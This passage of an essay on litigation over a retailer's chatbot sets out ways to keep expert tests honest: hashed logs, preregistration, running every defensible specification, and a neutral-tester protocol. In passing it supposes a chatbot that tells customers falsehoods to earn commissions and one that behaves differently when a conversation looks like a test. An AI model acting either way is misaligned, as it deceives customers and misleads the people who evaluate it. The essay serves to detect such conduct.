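The shop can often check the buyer's figures in its own records, because the buyer's conversations took place on its website. It may only need to know which accounts the buyer used, which is why Anthropic asked for the publishers' usernames. The buyer has no record of the shop's internal tests, so if the shop ran 14 and filed one, the buyer wouldn't know about the other 13. An order that bound only plaintiffs would make this imbalance worse, so the court should require the same disclosure from both parties.

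The judge could order each side to run its tests from dedicated accounts and produce the usage records. If the buyer reports one test of 400 conversations and the records show 9,600 conversations, the buyer could have run 24 tests of that size. The records won't show how many measures the expert applied to each transcript, so the expert would have to state that under oath. A neutral person should hold the list of accounts until the tests are over, or the shop could give those accounts a more careful version of the chatbot.

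If the shop rents its model from another company, that company's invoices provide a similar check on the shop. A developer that runs its own model has no outside supplier, so the buyer would have to rely on the developer's internal logs, a sworn list of tests from the employee in charge of testing, and the chance to question that employee.

Hashes can show whether anyone has altered a log. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character in the file changes the code, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct a long log from its hash. An expert could send the court a hash of that day's log every evening, keep the log private, and later prove that nobody had altered it since. If each day's log includes the previous day's hash, nobody can remove a day from the middle without detection.

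Balaji and colleagues use hashes in this way to track their own prompts. They also found that a model's name can later refer to a newer version, so a log should record the exact version that gave each answer. But a hash does not protect against tests that the expert ran elsewhere and never logged.

A party worried about disclosing its work product could give the full log under seal to the judge or a neutral expert. That person could check the 72 rows against the transcripts and tell the shop whether they match, without revealing any prompts.

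Courts can also punish concealment. Best Law Firms' *Are Your Expert's AI Prompts Discoverable?* warns companies that if they fail to preserve or disclose AI materials, a court can exclude their expert or give the jury an adverse instruction. Such an instruction may let jurors infer that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. Under Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can give one for lost electronic records only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of them, so a party whose expert carelessly failed to save transcripts would probably avoid the instruction. If the judge had ordered both sides at the start to log every test, another part of the rule would let the judge exclude evidence from a party that disobeyed.

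If the usage records show enough activity for 24 tests and the buyer accounts for only one, a judge could also infer that 24 were run and require a correction for that number. The correction would raise the p-value from 0.036 to about 0.86.

### Committing to a test in advance

Preregistration makes a confirmatory test harder to manipulate. Under Vaccaro's template, the researcher records the exact model version, the date of access, the settings and the verbatim text of every prompt. The researcher also states how refusals and malformed answers will be treated, and which model and instructions will grade the responses. A researcher who plans to try several prompts or models must list them all beforehand and report every result. The plan can include stages if it specifies in advance which pilot results would lead to which changes.

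A party could run tests privately and then register only the specification that worked. Vaccaro's template therefore requires a history of the pilot tests, although Vaccaro accepts that a dishonest researcher can lie about it. Lying is riskier in court than in a journal, because an expert would give the history under oath and the opponent could compare it with the usage records.

Thomas and colleagues propose a way to make rehearsal impossible. The researcher develops the procedure on existing models, registers it with a list of eligible future models, and runs the registered analysis on the first of these to be released. The method relies on their finding that about 73% of the false effects in their peer-review and calorie tasks did not appear on the next model.

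They followed the procedure themselves. They registered their plan on 25 March 2026, and xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, six days later. Seven configurations had produced a false effect on the previous model, and six of them did not produce one on Grok. In the earlier data, a researcher who deliberately registered the configuration that looked most likely to mislead would have failed to get a false effect at least 60% of the time. Real effects held up on a new model about as well as they did when measured again on the same model. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

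That 73% is less impressive than it sounds, because only 44 of the 184 usable results in the calorie task (24%) reached the threshold for a false effect, so a result picked at random would have missed it 76% of the time. Most of those false effects were probably noise, and a fresh set of food diaries might have removed them just as well. In the peer-review task, 26% of the false effects reappeared on the next model, although only 12% of all results reached the threshold. Some configurations in that task seem to have had a real bias that carried over from one model to another. Both tasks used only 100 items and two possible answers, so the method may work differently on open-ended conversations.

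Registering a plan to test a future model can't settle the buyer's claim, which is about a chatbot that already exists. Its successor's answers wouldn't show whether the old version lied. The method protects against rehearsal only because nobody can see the future model's answers when the researcher commits to a plan. With an existing model, either side can run the whole experiment privately, read the answers and then register the plan.

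A court could instead have each side send questions to a neutral tester without seeing the other's. After the parties fixed the rest of the plan, the tester would draw questions at random from the pool. A party could try its own questions on the chatbot beforehand but not its opponent's, and it couldn't choose which ones the tester drew. This protects less well than using an unreleased model, because a party can still learn a lot about how the chatbot answers similar questions.

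### Running every defensible specification

The parties could also run all the defensible specifications and report the whole distribution of results, instead of arguing about which specification is best. Vaccaro suggests registering the set of specifications in advance, together with the rule for combining the results.

Miao and colleagues used AI agents to map such a distribution. Agents with positive, negative or neutral beliefs about immigration logged about 6,000 analyses of how immigration affects support for welfare, and 4,392 passed an AI review for serious errors. The estimated effect was negative in 71% of those that passed and positive in the rest, with significant results in both directions. The choice of immigration measure had a large influence. Analyses that used the number of immigrants living in a country tended to give negative results, while those that used the number arriving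 tended to give positive ones.

They then defined an "m-value", which measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run. For a reported result t, it is

m = 2 × min(share of analyses with results ≤ t, share with results ≥ t).

The m-value describes how a result would vary across different analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value describes how it would vary if the same analysis were run on new data. Among 897 analyses by 42 human research teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from typical draws from the agents' distribution. Among the statistically significant human analyses, the share was 40%.

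Miao and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with substantial selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human analyses used types of statistical model that the agents never tried, so some of those analyses may look extreme only because people and agents work differently. The m-values also depend on the agents and their instructions, although a second AI system agreed with the first on 93% of the classifications at the 0.05 level.

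If none of the buyer's other 71 specifications showed a larger rise than the filed one, the filed result's m-value would be 2 × 1/72, or about 0.03. The judge would know the result came from the edge of the distribution. In a chatbot test, though, each new framing or version requires new conversations, so the spread reflects chance as well as the expert's choices. An extreme result may also be the relevant one. If the shop instructed its chatbot to earn commissions, it wouldn't matter much that praise and rankings had no effect.

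The shop could use agents this way even if the buyer had deleted its failed tests. Mapping the immigration question cost about $100. The agents would show what the buyer's expert could have found by searching, but not what the expert tried.

Someone still has to decide which specifications are defensible. Miao and colleagues gave their agents a list of seven kinds of choice, while Balaji and colleagues worked out the list afterwards from the code. Balaji's group examined 204 analyses by AI agents and 19 by human teams of whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Their software found 777 options across 317 "forks", or questions on which an analyst had to choose between incompatible answers. Only 17 of the forks both came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and divided the analysts substantially.

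A list written in advance would have missed many of these choices. In the code, 60% of the most common decision points had no counterpart in the list earlier researchers had prepared for the same AI analyses. The software is less reliable for rare choices. When Balaji and colleagues reran the whole process, it reproduced all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached, but many rarer ones changed. Some forks also combined two separate choices. The work cost $804 and covers only one dataset.

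Even 17 forks with two options each would produce 131,072 specifications. If each needed 400 new conversations, running them all would cost over $1 million. Many analytic choices need no new conversations because the expert can apply them to existing transcripts. For the rest, the parties could draw 100 specifications at random and run them for about $800. They should agree on the list before seeing any results. Balaji and colleagues designed their display with this in mind, so it shows which forks most affect the outcome but not which option would push the result in a particular direction.

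### A protocol for the warranty case

The parties could combine these ideas in one test:

1. The shop preserves the version of the chatbot that the buyer used, including its system prompt, and gives a neutral tester a working copy. The tester records the exact version behind every answer.
2. Each side privately submits 300 warranty questions to the tester. The tester adds 600 that customers really asked in the months around the buyer's purchase, drawn at random from the shop's logs with personal details removed.
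3. The parties agree on one incentive, a commission on each warranty sold. The control prompt offers the same commission for polite closing remarks.
4. The parties file a plan with one primary measure, outright false statements as a share of all conversations. Refusals stay in the total and don't count as false. The chatbot gets one attempt at each question, at the temperature the shop uses.
5. The tester draws 100 of the buyer's questions, 100 of the shop's and 200 of the customers'. The tester asks each question twice, once with each prompt, in random order. The 800 conversations cost $16.
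6. Two people grade every answer without knowing which prompt produced it or who supplied the question. A third settles disagreements. Nobody calculates a result until the grading is finished.
7. The analysis counts the questions for which exactly one of the two answers was false, and tests whether the commission produced more of those falsehoods than the control, at the 5% level.
8. Both sides must report the result, whichever side it helps. Each must also list its earlier comparisons, which the court treats as exploratory, and neither may file another test of the same claim without disclosing all the tests it ran.

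If the commission raises the rate of false answers from 6% to 12%, this test has about an 84% chance of detecting the increase. If the shop wants to claim that the commission makes no important difference, the plan should define "no important difference" in advance, for example as an increase of less than 5 percentage points. If the true rate were 6% in both groups, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 3.3 points either side of the observed difference, so the test could often rule out an increase of 5 points or more.

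The tester should also report the results separately for the three sources of questions. If the commission added 24 points on the buyer's questions and nothing on the others, the average increase would still be 6 points, but the buyer could hardly claim that the commission affected customers in general. With only 100 or 200 questions from each source, these figures would be rough.

The protocol measures how the chatbot responds to a commission, so the buyer would still need evidence that the shop's instructions gave it a commission. A judge may not be able to make either party take part. But a party that refused would have to defend its own test as reliable, and the judge could ask why it had turned down a $16 alternative.

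### A court-appointed expert

If the parties can't agree on a tester, a federal judge can appoint an expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, either at a party's request or on the judge's own initiative. In most civil cases, the judge decides how the parties share the expert's fee. The judge also decides whether the jury may be told that the court appointed the expert. Both sides can still call their own experts.

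In *Court-Appointed Experts*, Cecil and Willging (1993) studied why judges rarely appoint their own experts. One reason was that few cases seemed to need one. A dispute over a chatbot test may be a better candidate than most, because the parties disagree about a measurement that a neutral person can make at little expense. Courts have also used more ambitious help. A 2001 report for the Federal Judicial Center describes two kinds of independent panels in the litigation over silicone breast implants.

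Cecil and Willging also found that an appointed expert's report strongly influences the outcome, so jurors might defer to it too readily. But Feldstein, Cyr and Horn, in *Experts in Patent Cases*, discuss a case in which the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld an appointment and noted that the jury had departed from the expert's opinions.

A neutral expert has no reason to favour either side but faces the same choices as any other expert. If the expert designs the test alone, they could still reword the question after reading some transcripts. The judge should therefore appoint the expert to carry out a plan that both sides have seen, and require the same log from the neutral expert as from the parties' own experts.

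### Objections to the protocol

Lawyers may investigate less if they expect to disclose their failures. Cox (2026), in *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking*, already warns company lawyers that AI testing can become a "discovery trap". The protocol reduces this risk because the duty to disclose applies only to a party that relies on a test of this kind. A lawyer who tries 72 specifications and then proves the case in another way would not have to disclose them. A lawyer who relies on a test could list the other specifications without giving their wording. Under Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a federal judge can also order that this disclosure does not waive protection for anything else. Some lawyers would still decide not to file a single success among 71 failures, which is a benefit of the protocol.

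Cost is a more serious problem for a small plaintiff. At a minute per answer, two people would need about 27 hours between them to each grade the 800 answers, and the tester and lawyers would also charge for their time. The total could easily exceed the value of a damaged appliance. The judge could make the shop pay most of an appointed expert's fee, at least at first. In a small case, it may be enough for the buyer to hand over the 72 rows and for the shop to rerun the filed test. Many buyers could rely on a single authentic transcript instead. The full protocol makes more sense in a class action or a regulator's case, where thousands of customers share the cost.

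The old version of the chatbot may no longer exist. If the shop rented the model from a company that has since withdrawn it, neither side can run a confirmatory test, and the shop may not be at fault for the loss. The parties would then have to rely on the old results, corrected for the number of tests, and on the customer logs, because a test of the replacement version would be a poor substitute. As soon as a dispute begins, the buyer should ask the shop to preserve the version, and the shop should ask its supplier to do the same.

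Finally, a chatbot may behave differently when a conversation looks like a test, or the shop may supply a copy that is more careful than the one customers used. Using real customers' questions makes the test look more natural. It also lets graders score the answers that customers originally received to the 200 logged questions and compare them with the tester's answers under the shop's original instructions, which would take 200 extra conversations. If 18 of the customers' answers were false and only 4 of the tester's were, the difference would probably not be due to chance, and the shop would have to explain it. If the shop never used a commission, the logs can't be used to check the answers given with one.
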